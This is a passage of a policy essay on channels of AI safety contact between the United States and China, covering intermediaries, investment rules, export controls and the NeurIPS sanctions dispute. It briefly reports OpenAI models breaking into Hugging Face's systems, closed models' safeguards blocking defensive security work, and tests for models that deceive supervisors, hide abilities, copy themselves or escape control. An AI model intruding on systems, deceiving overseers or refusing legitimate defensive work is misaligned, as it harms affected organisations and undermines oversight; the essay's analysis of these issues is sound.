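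The coalition brought together the companies that were missing from one side or the other in Geneva and at the scientists' meetings. They probably found the subject easy to agree on because a standard on tampering protects developers, and every company wants its models safe from thieves and saboteurs. The coalition did not attempt a rule requiring companies to delay dangerous models, which would protect other people but put the developer at a disadvantage.

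### Kissinger's last visit and Schmidt's several roles

Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser had opened relations with Communist China in 1971, took up AI in his nineties. In July 2023, aged 100, he flew to Beijing and met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Caixin Global (2023) reports that they discussed Taiwan, Ukraine and AI, and the state newspaper Global Times also mentions the discussion of AI.

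The next day Kissinger met Xi Jinping. *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the history of U.S.-China relations, Taiwan and the hope that Kissinger would help to repair ties. It does not mention AI, but such summaries are selective, so Kissinger may still have raised it with Xi.

Beijing welcomed the visitor warmly because it wanted Washington to lift technology restrictions and expected new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. The San Juan Daily Star reported that Zhu Feng of Nanjing University saw the visit as a sign of Beijing's anxiety about how to influence Americans. A government that hopes to use a visitor will give him a hearing, but it may be interested in something other than his views on AI.

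That autumn he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out a plan in Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They drew on the Cold War, when two hostile powers found that they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others and in avoiding accidents. But they also listed three ways in which AI differs:

1. Private companies, rather than governments, lead its development, and in their race with each other they will give too little weight to national interests.
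2. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily observe software.
3. AI advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades.

The essay therefore called on each company able to train new models to set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work, and on the United States to require developers to test models for extreme risks before releasing them. It also proposed that Biden and Xi discuss AI privately around their meeting in California that November, then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, modelled on Track II. Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause in development, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

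Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI at that meeting. Kissinger, who died two weeks later, may have helped bring this about. He had access to both governments, and the timing is consistent with that. But the two governments were already preparing the summit, others were also urging them to discuss AI, and the presidents did not announce a joint advisory group of scientists, the most distinctive part of his plan.

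People who had worked with Kissinger continued the talks with China. One of them, Mundie, leads the American side of the CPIFA dialogue. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) notes that he wrote a book on AI, *Genesis*, with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

Schmidt had been in Beijing with Kissinger in November 2019, when he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on competing with China. Two weeks earlier, the commission had warned Congress that strategic competitors would use AI to threaten Americans. In Beijing, according to the hosts' summary, he told Fu Ying that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency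 Project, reconstructs the trip from emails, flight records and public documents, and presents the two messages as contradictory. They are compatible if one thinks that China is a serious rival and that talking to it is useful, but each audience heard the message it was more likely to welcome.

The Project's financial findings are more damaging to him as an intermediary. In the same year, a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund feeding Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. Emails also show his private staff asking the commission's employees to help find people for him to meet "in a personal capacity". None of this shows that money shaped his advice, and his commission's final report used Hillhouse as an example of the competition America faced. But an American official who read about the investment would have a reason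 to discount what he said about cooperation.

In July 2025 Schmidt appeared on stage with Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reported the general message that countries should cooperate more on AI. According to Yicai Global's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025), Schmidt wanted an international consensus on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn autonomously. Li's Chinese report of the event, *施密特与沈向洋议AI* (2025), says Schmidt cited Kissinger's view that the two countries can reach agreement when they share a goal.

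Self-copying is also on the scientists' Beijing list of red lines. An American businessman proposing the same limit to a Chinese audience is modest evidence of a shared vocabulary outside universities. At home, however, he had argued in 2021 against regulating AI before "something bad happens", saying that rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. He also opposed the six-month pause that some researchers proposed in 2023, saying it would benefit China. He may have changed his mind as the models improved. A limit that both countries accept would also meet his objection, since neither would fall behind.

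### Zhang Hongjiang and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Zhang Hongjiang worked as a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in California and then at Microsoft's new research laboratory in Beijing, ran the Chinese software company Kingsoft, and became a venture investor. In 2018 he became the founding chairman of BAAI, an institute that brought together leading universities and technology companies with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government.

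Microsoft's Beijing laboratory connects several of the go-betweens, who worked for the company long before any of them was known for discussing catastrophic risk. Kai-Fu Lee founded the laboratory in 1998 to hire talented engineers, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Harry Shum each ran it later. Mundie oversaw Microsoft's research from the United States.

BAAI's conference in June 2023 presented AI safety to a large Chinese audience. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online, and a deputy science minister, Wu Zhaohui, and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind were among the foreign companies represented. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* adds speakers from Nvidia and from the Chinese companies Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, which specialises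 in speech recognition. Synced (2023) lists four Turing Award winners on the programme, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

A full-day forum dealt with safety and alignment. Longport (2023), an investors' news service, published the programme in advance. It listed a speech by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, followed by questions, then a conversation between Yao and Stuart Russell, and a closing lecture by Hinton.

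"The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," Altman said by video link, as quoted by Li in *OpenAI CEO*. He wanted China to play a key part in shaping the safeguards for powerful systems. Global Times' *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) put his praise for Chinese AI talent in its headline. According to Business Standard (2023), he also said, without naming a model or a date, that OpenAI planned to release more open-source models as part of its work on safety. He was on a world tour to promote AI governance and made much the same appeal in other capitals. He did not promise his Chinese audience any particular test or delay to a release.

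Russell and Yao's conversation at the forum seems to have led to further meetings. Four months later, they helped convene the first scientists' dialogue. In March 2024 BAAI helped host the second, which produced the five red lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* records that Zhang Hongjiang and his successor as chairman, Huang Tiejun, worked with the other participants there. Russell and Yao might have found each other anyway, since both were prominent and worried about AI. But BAAI gave Western safety researchers an audience in Beijing and then a place to negotiate a text, which an American institution could not have done so easily.

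Zhang was the host. He had enough standing with officials to hold such an event, knew how American research companies work and led BAAI, which had its own budget. Hosting is less visible than signing a statement, and a host is perhaps harder to replace. The role also depends on the host's institution, and the US government put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025.

### Kai-Fu Lee and Alvin Wang Graylin

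Kai-Fu Lee founded Microsoft's laboratory, then ran Google's business in China until 2009. He later set up the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and, after that, the model developer 01.AI. In 2019 he and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, led a council on AI governance at the World Economic Forum, and that November he dined with Schmidt in Beijing. He was also among the chief executives who heard the scientists present their red lines in 2024.

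Lee is an investor and also runs 01.AI, so he could have made such a text policy there without persuading anyone else. None of the five signatories from leading developers between 2023 and 2025 came from 01.AI. That is little evidence of how the company tests its models, because a firm can test carefully without signing anything. But it does show that attending a presentation is weak evidence of accepting its claims.

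Alvin Wang Graylin, who ran the China business of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC, contributes mainly by writing. In January 2025 he and Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, published an essay in MIT Technology Review, "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race". He can explain Chinese companies to American readers from experience. But he does not run a laboratory that trains frontier models, so, like a scholar, he can change how those laboratories behave only by convincing the people who run them.

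### How an investor could carry a norm

An investor has four ways to influence how a company treats safety. The most direct is a seat on the board. Directors approve budgets and choose the chief executive. A director who knew how American laboratories test for dangerous abilities could ask to see the results of such tests before the company releases a model.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. They might require the company to publish a safety policy or let outsiders test its largest models, just as they already require audited accounts. Investors have the most leverage before the company receives the money, but a company with several eager investors can choose a less demanding one.

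The third way is to choose founders who already care about safety. This leaves almost no evidence, because an investor can give many reasons for backing someone. The last way is to introduce people. For example, an investor who knows a safety researcher in San Francisco and a chief executive in Beijing can arrange for them to meet.

The clearest records are of introductions. On his 2019 trip, Schmidt met Lee and also Neil Shen, the founding partner of Sequoia Capital China, with whom he spoke at a round table. Shen's firm later became an early backer of Moonshot AI, a leading developer. A safety norm could have passed through this contact, but the Tech Transparency Project's account of the trip does not show that one did.

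The Schmidt foundation's investment had little chance of serving as a channel for AI safety. A feeder fund collects money from several investors and passes it to a main fund, whose managers choose the companies. An investor in the feeder fund normally has no seat on those companies' boards and does not negotiate with their founders. To impose a safety condition, the foundation would have had to persuade Hillhouse to adopt it for all its investments, and $17 million would have given it little influence over a firm that Schmidt's own commission described as a "$60 billion behemoth".

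Investors can also shape a field more slowly, by funding education. Zhang Lei, the founder of Hillhouse, paid for a school of artificial intelligence at Renmin University in Beijing. A donor could fund a professorship in testing models for dangerous abilities, and graduates would take those skills to many companies.

### How American venture capital withdrew

Sequoia Capital, the well-known Silicon Valley investment firm, announced in June 2023 that it would split into three independent businesses. The Chinese business, led by Shen, took the name HongShan. The partners said that running a global business had grown more complex and that their companies in different regions were beginning to compete. Political pressure was also growing. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened an inquiry into the Chinese firm's investments that year. GGV Capital, another large investor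 with businesses in both countries, soon announced its own split.

In February 2024 the committee reported that five American venture firms, including GGV and Sequoia's former Chinese arm, had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies in critical technologies. Of this, $1.9 billion went to AI companies that the committee linked to the Chinese military or to human rights abuses. The report treated these investments as a danger in themselves. It did not discuss whether an American director might have made any of the companies more careful, though that question would have had little relevance to makers of surveillance cameras.

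The separation went beyond venture capital. By October 2024, the American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue agreed there had been "increasing separation" since the previous December, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

A split like this removes working ties as well as money. Partners in one firm share research, meet each other's founders and have a financial reason to answer each other's calls. After the split, Shen's colleagues in California no longer had a financial reason to tell him how American developers were preparing for dangerous models.

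### The outbound investment rule

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The administration argued in the order that, besides money, American investors bring benefits such as "managerial assistance" and access to "investment and talent networks". The government wanted to keep these benefits from Chinese companies because they help a company succeed. Investors might also use the same means to spread safety norms, but a good adviser cannot easily teach a company to be cautious without also making it more competent.

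The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It sorts investments in AI companies partly by purpose, and bans those in systems meant exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. It also sorts them by the computing power used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | Report the investment to the Treasury |
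| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ | Not invest |

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, shows how the thresholds work. The model has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard estimate allows six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore:

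6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about thirty times the reporting threshold and less than a third of the threshold for the general ban. The biological threshold does not apply, because Kimi K2 is a general language model. On computing power alone, an American could therefore have invested in its developer, Moonshot, and reported the deal, as long as the company had no other model or business that the rule bans. Moonshot would have had to train a model of the same size on more than 52 trillion tokens to cross the general ban's threshold.

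Mistakenly counting all trillion parameters, rather than only the active ones, would give about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the ban's threshold. The estimate leaves out some computation, including later rounds of training, but the omitted computation would have to more than triple the total to change the result.

The rule's exceptions affect investors' influence more than its thresholds do. An American may generally buy publicly traded shares in a Chinese AI company, and may put up to $2 million into a fund as a passive partner. Larger fund stakes qualify if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use the money for restricted deals. A new stake like the Schmidt foundation's $17 million would need such a promise. But these exceptions do not cover an investor who gains rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders, such as a board seat. The rule thus leaves more room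 for a passive shareholder than for one who could ask about safety tests.

Congress put the restrictions into law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The law added hypersonic technology and high-performance computing to the list and extended the restrictions beyond China to several other countries, including Russia and Iran. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. American investors in late 2026 therefore had to plan for rules that might change again within months, and that uncertainty was itself a reason not to invest.

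As Chinese companies train larger models, more of them cross the thresholds above which Americans may not invest. Investors are therefore least able to serve as a channel for AI safety at the companies whose models could do the most harm.

### Manus

Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis, became popular soon after its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025. The next month Benchmark, a San Francisco venture firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. The Treasury then asked whether the deal fell under the new rule. Manus had not trained a large model of its own and built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. A threshold based on training was therefore little help in judging the deal, since a company can build a risky agent without training a large model.

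Manus's founders moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and cut most of their staff in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Full ownership gives a buyer more power over safety practice than any board seat. As the owner, Meta could have made Manus follow Meta's procedures for testing and monitoring agents.

This time the Chinese government objected. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The case was discouraging for founders who hoped to operate in both countries, because the US government had questioned an American investment on the grounds that the company was too Chinese, and the Chinese government still treated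 the company as Chinese after it had left.

What happened to Manus gives entrepreneurs a reason to choose one country early and avoid investors in the other. Few people would describe Manus as a safety channel, though, and neither government was trying to stop a safety norm.

### Access bans and the distillation dispute

Company relations also worsened because American developers restricted Chinese access to their models. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access from China to its developer interface (API). In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore, for example, could no longer lawfully use Claude. Anthropic cited security concerns, since Chinese law can require companies to share data with the state.

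The companies also accused Chinese developers of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that this was a safety problem as well as theft, because a model distilled in this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer who wants ability will collect the useful answers and has no reason to keep the refusals. However, the developer could add its own safeguards later, so the argument depends on how carefully Chinese companies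 train and test the finished model. Engineers could better judge this if they were able to meet and compare their tests.

By September 2026 the US government had taken up the accusation and was threatening sanctions, while Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook", as NPR reported. The dispute makes even harmless contact harder. To compare safety tests properly, two companies need to run them on each other's models, and a long series of test questions can look like an attempt at distillation. A lawyer at an American company would now hesitate to approve such testing.

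American companies disagree about Chinese models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a "bitter dispute" broke out in July 2026 over Kimi K3 and other Chinese models that anyone can download. That September, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave the UN Security Council a practical argument for them. OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems over the summer. When his team tried to use closed American models for its defence, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Safeguards that one company adopts as a norm of responsible release can therefore push careful users towards a competitor with fewer safeguards. This is a reason for companies in both countries to agree on who should have access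 to models' cybersecurity abilities.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the same Security Council session. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways for governments to verify them. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. His requests were more specific than those in his speech to BAAI's conference three years earlier, but he was addressing governments rather than Chinese companies.

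Some leaders of Chinese laboratories may be receptive. According to a 2026 essay published by Tsinghua CISS, there are signs of convergence, with the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence. These public statements do not show that the executives have communicated with each other.

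American executives with products to sell still visit China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. But when American AI companies called that September for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced models, the proposal went over badly in China, according to Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology who had attended several Track II meetings there that summer. The companies were ahead of their Chinese competitors, had barred Chinese customers and were accusing those competitors of theft, so a Chinese executive could easily conclude that the agreement would keep Chinese companies behind.

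## How export controls and sanctions lists limit contact

American researchers who want to compare safety tests with Chinese colleagues must follow US export law, which lets them discuss nearly anything already published. Whether they can discuss unpublished work can depend on details such as their plans to publish some code later. Funders and institutions often set stricter limits.

### What counts as an export

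The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning information needed to develop, make or use a product. Shipping a chip to Beijing and emailing its design there are both exports. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner also requires any permission that an export would. A release can happen in a conversation, in a letter or when someone looks at a screen.

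Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor at Berkeley who shows such code to a visiting Chinese student has therefore exported it to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status. The many Chinese-born researchers who have become citizens or permanent residents can therefore work on the same terms as their US-born colleagues.

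Four exclusions matter to researchers:

1. **Published information**, meaning anything the public can get without restriction, for example on a website or at an open conference. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that someone sends to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers in order to publish it.
2. **Fundamental research**, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.
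3. **Teaching** in a university's regular courses.
4. **Work on public technical standards**, including procedures for checking that a product conforms. This exclusion mostly covers technology in the least sensitive categories.

The last could be useful for AI safety, since American and Chinese engineers could develop a common testing standard under it.

Whether something outside all four exclusions needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use. Much ordinary software falls into a residual category called EAR99, which Americans can usually send to China without a licence. Code for testing a chatbot would probably fall into this category and need no licence unless the recipient is on the Entity List.

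### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government believes are acting, or may act, against its national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list.

Each entry specifies which items need a licence. Exporters need one to supply Zhipu or BAAI with any item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 software, and officials presume they will refuse applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security also rules out nearly all the usual licence exceptions. BAAI's entry extends to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

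Export controls restrict what people send to a listed organisation. They don't stop an American from meeting its staff, reading its papers, downloading its models or signing a statement with its scientists. The regulations don't cover published information, so an American may share it with a listed institute as freely as with anyone else.

### An example with a colleague at BAAI

Suppose an American researcher has a colleague at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). She wants to discuss a published method for testing whether a model deceives its supervisors, share the unpublished code that runs the test, and let him use computers in the United States.

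| What she does | Does she need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the published method | No | Published information is outside the regulations |
| Shares code from open university research that she intends to publish | No | The exclusion for fundamental research applies |
| Shares code that her employer keeps private | Yes, and officials would probably refuse it | The code is subject to the regulations, and BAAI's entry covers all such items |
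| Lets him use the computers remotely | Probably not for the computing alone | The chips stay in the United States, but any private code he can read through the account counts as a release |

A researcher at an American company needs no licence to discuss a test of AI models with a Chinese colleague as long as she keeps to what she and others have published or intend to publish. If he asks why the test fails on a certain model and she answers from her company's private engineering knowledge, she may be releasing technology, which can require a licence.

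Sharing the code raises a problem particular to safety research. Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass without making it any safer. But the exclusion for fundamental research no longer applies once a researcher or company decides to keep results private, so sharing a secret test with BAAI without a licence is unlawful. The researcher could publish the code and withhold only the questions, and her colleague could then run the same kind of test with his own questions. If he worked at an unlisted Chinese university, she could probably send him both the code and the questions.

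Remote computing was a well-known gap in the controls. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill to close it, told Congress that controls on "physical" exports do not cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau's rule of November 2026 concerns large data centres abroad and would seldom affect a loan of computing power between two researchers. But the regulations also limit American support for certain military-intelligence uses, wherever the computers are. Since Commerce has accused BAAI of building models for defence, a careful lawyer would want to know what the colleague planned to run.

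### The listings of Zhipu and BAAI

The US Commerce Department added ten companies in the Zhipu group to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it accused them of advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It added BAAI on 25 March. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

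The committee must base a listing on specific facts, but neither notice identifies a military customer, a contract or a project. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether BAAI worked closely with the armed forces or only did research that they might use.

Zhipu played down the commercial damage and said it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. BAAI asked Washington to reverse its decision. BAAI's statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025), compared AI to electricity and called the listing contrary to "the spirit of scientific innovation and global cooperation".

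Zhipu, through its signatories, and BAAI, as a host, had both been unusually active in the scientists' dialogues. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Zhipu's listing would probably affect such cooperation.

There is little public evidence that the listings reduced contact in the dialogues themselves. Zhipu's Tang Jie signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines later in 2025. The next two IDAIS meetings took place in Shanghai and London, but the series had also moved to a new city each time before the listings. An American laboratory may have decided not to send someone to a meeting with BAAI, but such decisions rarely become public.

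### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers have used the authors and joint papers at NeurIPS, an AI conference, to measure ties between the United States and China. In March 2026 the foundation that runs it announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected. The foundation is based in California, so it has to obey American sanctions law wherever the conference takes place.

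The conference's policy mistakenly referred to a much wider database than the list that applied, the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. That list covers people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business, such as terrorist groups and drug traffickers. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the wider database contained dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies CloudWalk and Megvii. The Treasury had put these two on a separate list that stops Americans from buying their shares, which is no reason to reject their papers.

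Chinese researchers reacted within days. Senior scientists resigned from roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

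NeurIPS withdrew the rule after four days. In its apology, it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its "mandatory compliance obligations". By April the remaining obstacles came from the Chinese side. The Wire China reported that month that Chinese bodies had revoked funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and that some scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee peer review. Unofficial dialogues reach a few dozen people, but thousands of researchers from both countries publish at this conference, so a lasting boycott would reduce contact more than losing one dialogue would.

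### Limits that institutions and funders add

The NeurIPS rule is the clearest recorded case of overcompliance, in which an organisation forbids something that the law allows. Universities and companies have the same incentive to overcomply, because an employer may face penalties if its lawyer wrongly approves an exchange with a listed institute but loses little if the lawyer wrongly forbids one. An American professor's university may therefore forbid a conversation that needs no licence.

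Funders can go further than export law by attaching conditions to their money. The US National Science Foundation used to approve some work with restricted foreign institutions case by case, but in July 2026 it moved to a full ban on working with these institutions or their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Pentagon placed research funding restrictions on dozens of Chinese universities, and Beijing objected in October 2026 (CNA, 2026, *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*).

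A researcher who accepts the grant has to accept its terms, so following them is not overcompliance. If the American in the example had such a grant, and the foundation counted BAAI as a restricted institution, she could still lawfully send her colleague the code. But a joint paper based on it could put her funding at risk, even if everything in the paper was public.

### Which safety topics are safe to discuss

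An organiser who has dealt with the law still has to worry about giving away too much. Guest and colleagues warn that a safety dialogue may spread ideas for building more powerful AI, and give three reasons why this would be harmful:

- Laboratories may refuse to let their staff attend.
- Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.
- More groups would be able to build such systems, which would make it harder to agree on limits and more likely that one of them acts recklessly.

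They advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics, invite people who will follow them and focus on conceptual questions. They would also avoid discussing military uses of AI, because the subject encourages participants to think about winning.

Sheehan (2026) makes a bolder proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. He accepts that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it, so he would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, he argues that Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If the details seem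 too risky to share, he suggests that participants could discuss general approaches to testing.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a similar list of topics for the official talks, including tests before release, "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), alignment and ways to keep a model inside a secure environment. They would leave out Chinese access to the most capable American models. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to the model with an export control order.

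The subjects on these lists carry different risks. Describing how a company reports accidents, or who can stop a release, gives a rival almost nothing, and China could in return describe its years of experience registering and testing models. Methods for keeping a model obedient are more sensitive, because an obedient model is also a better product. Tests for biological or cyberattack abilities are the most sensitive, because a good set of questions shows an attacker which steps are difficult. These are also the tests that the scientists, in their statements, most want developers to have. Following Guest and colleagues' advice to stay conceptual would therefore make a meeting easier to hold but leave out much of what a testing engineer needs to know.

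Export law is a poor guide to these risks because it depends mainly on whether information is public and who receives it, not on whether it would help someone cause harm. Organisers can give anyone a published paper on how models hide their abilities, but they need a licence to give BAAI a private and fairly harmless script for marking test answers. They therefore need a lawyer to check whether they can legally share something and an engineer to judge whether it could help someone cause harm.

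### Chips in exchange for safety

Chinese participants often want to discuss the export controls themselves, as they did in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs reports that after President Trump returned to office, the two governments' AI negotiations were mostly about chips and computing power.

One way to deal with this would be a trade in which Washington lets China buy better chips and Beijing accepts limits on its AI models. There is a reasonable case for it. Delaying a powerful model costs a developer money, and Chinese companies suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep them behind. Better chips would compensate them and ease that suspicion. Washington could also stop the sales if China broke its promise. Rival powers have made such bargains before. In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to limit their missile defences because the other did.

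Sheehan argues that the talks must not become this kind of bargaining. The safety of advanced AI is a complicated, changing problem that a government has to want to solve and keep working on, and a government that treats safety as a concession to foreigners will do the work half-heartedly. If Chinese officials only want relief from the controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away. He prefers "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and they exchange methods so that both do it better.

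MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and reject a deal in which China gets more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models. They likewise think Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

Sheehan's objection is convincing for research and testing, where a reluctant company can easily comply without making a real effort. It is weaker for measures that are simple to describe and check. A DNA supplier can screen its orders properly even if its government agreed to the rule only to get chips. Another weakness of a trade is that China could stop testing its models at any time and keep the chips that had already arrived. The United States could reduce this risk by approving chips in small batches.

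China may also want the chips less than it did. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Washington would therefore probably have to offer something better than the H200, and few members of Congress would support that.

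### The restrictions of November 2026

Instead, the administration tightened the controls. The new rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule followed an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

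The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes:

1. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
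2. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.
3. The Bureau formally removed a category created in January 2025 to control the weights of some AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the figures it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit figures, so the threshold works out as:

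12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

A safety team that rents eight or sixteen chips to test a model is far below the threshold. But the threshold applies to the total for a data centre, or for several linked ones, so a small laboratory's rental could count alongside a large developer's. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators may find it simpler to turn away all Chinese customers, and a Chinese group that tests models for safety would then lose access along with the companies the rule targets.

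The tightening did not prevent an agreement on AI that same week. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. This supports the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, that even stricter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". But neither side gave up much in the agreement. Beijing might react differently if the Americans asked it to delay a Chinese model the same week they cut off more chips.

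### The defence of the controls

The controls exist for reasons that have little to do with dialogue. If BAAI did build AI for the Chinese armed forces, its help with a meeting on red lines is a poor reason to send it American technology. The law also barely restricts the discussion of open research, which is the most useful kind of contact between scientists.

Supporters also argue that an American lead makes AI safer. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks. A lead may also give companies more time for testing, because a company that is a year ahead can delay a model to test it further, which a company only a few weeks ahead will be afraid to do. It is uncertain how much time the controls add, and Sheehan points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

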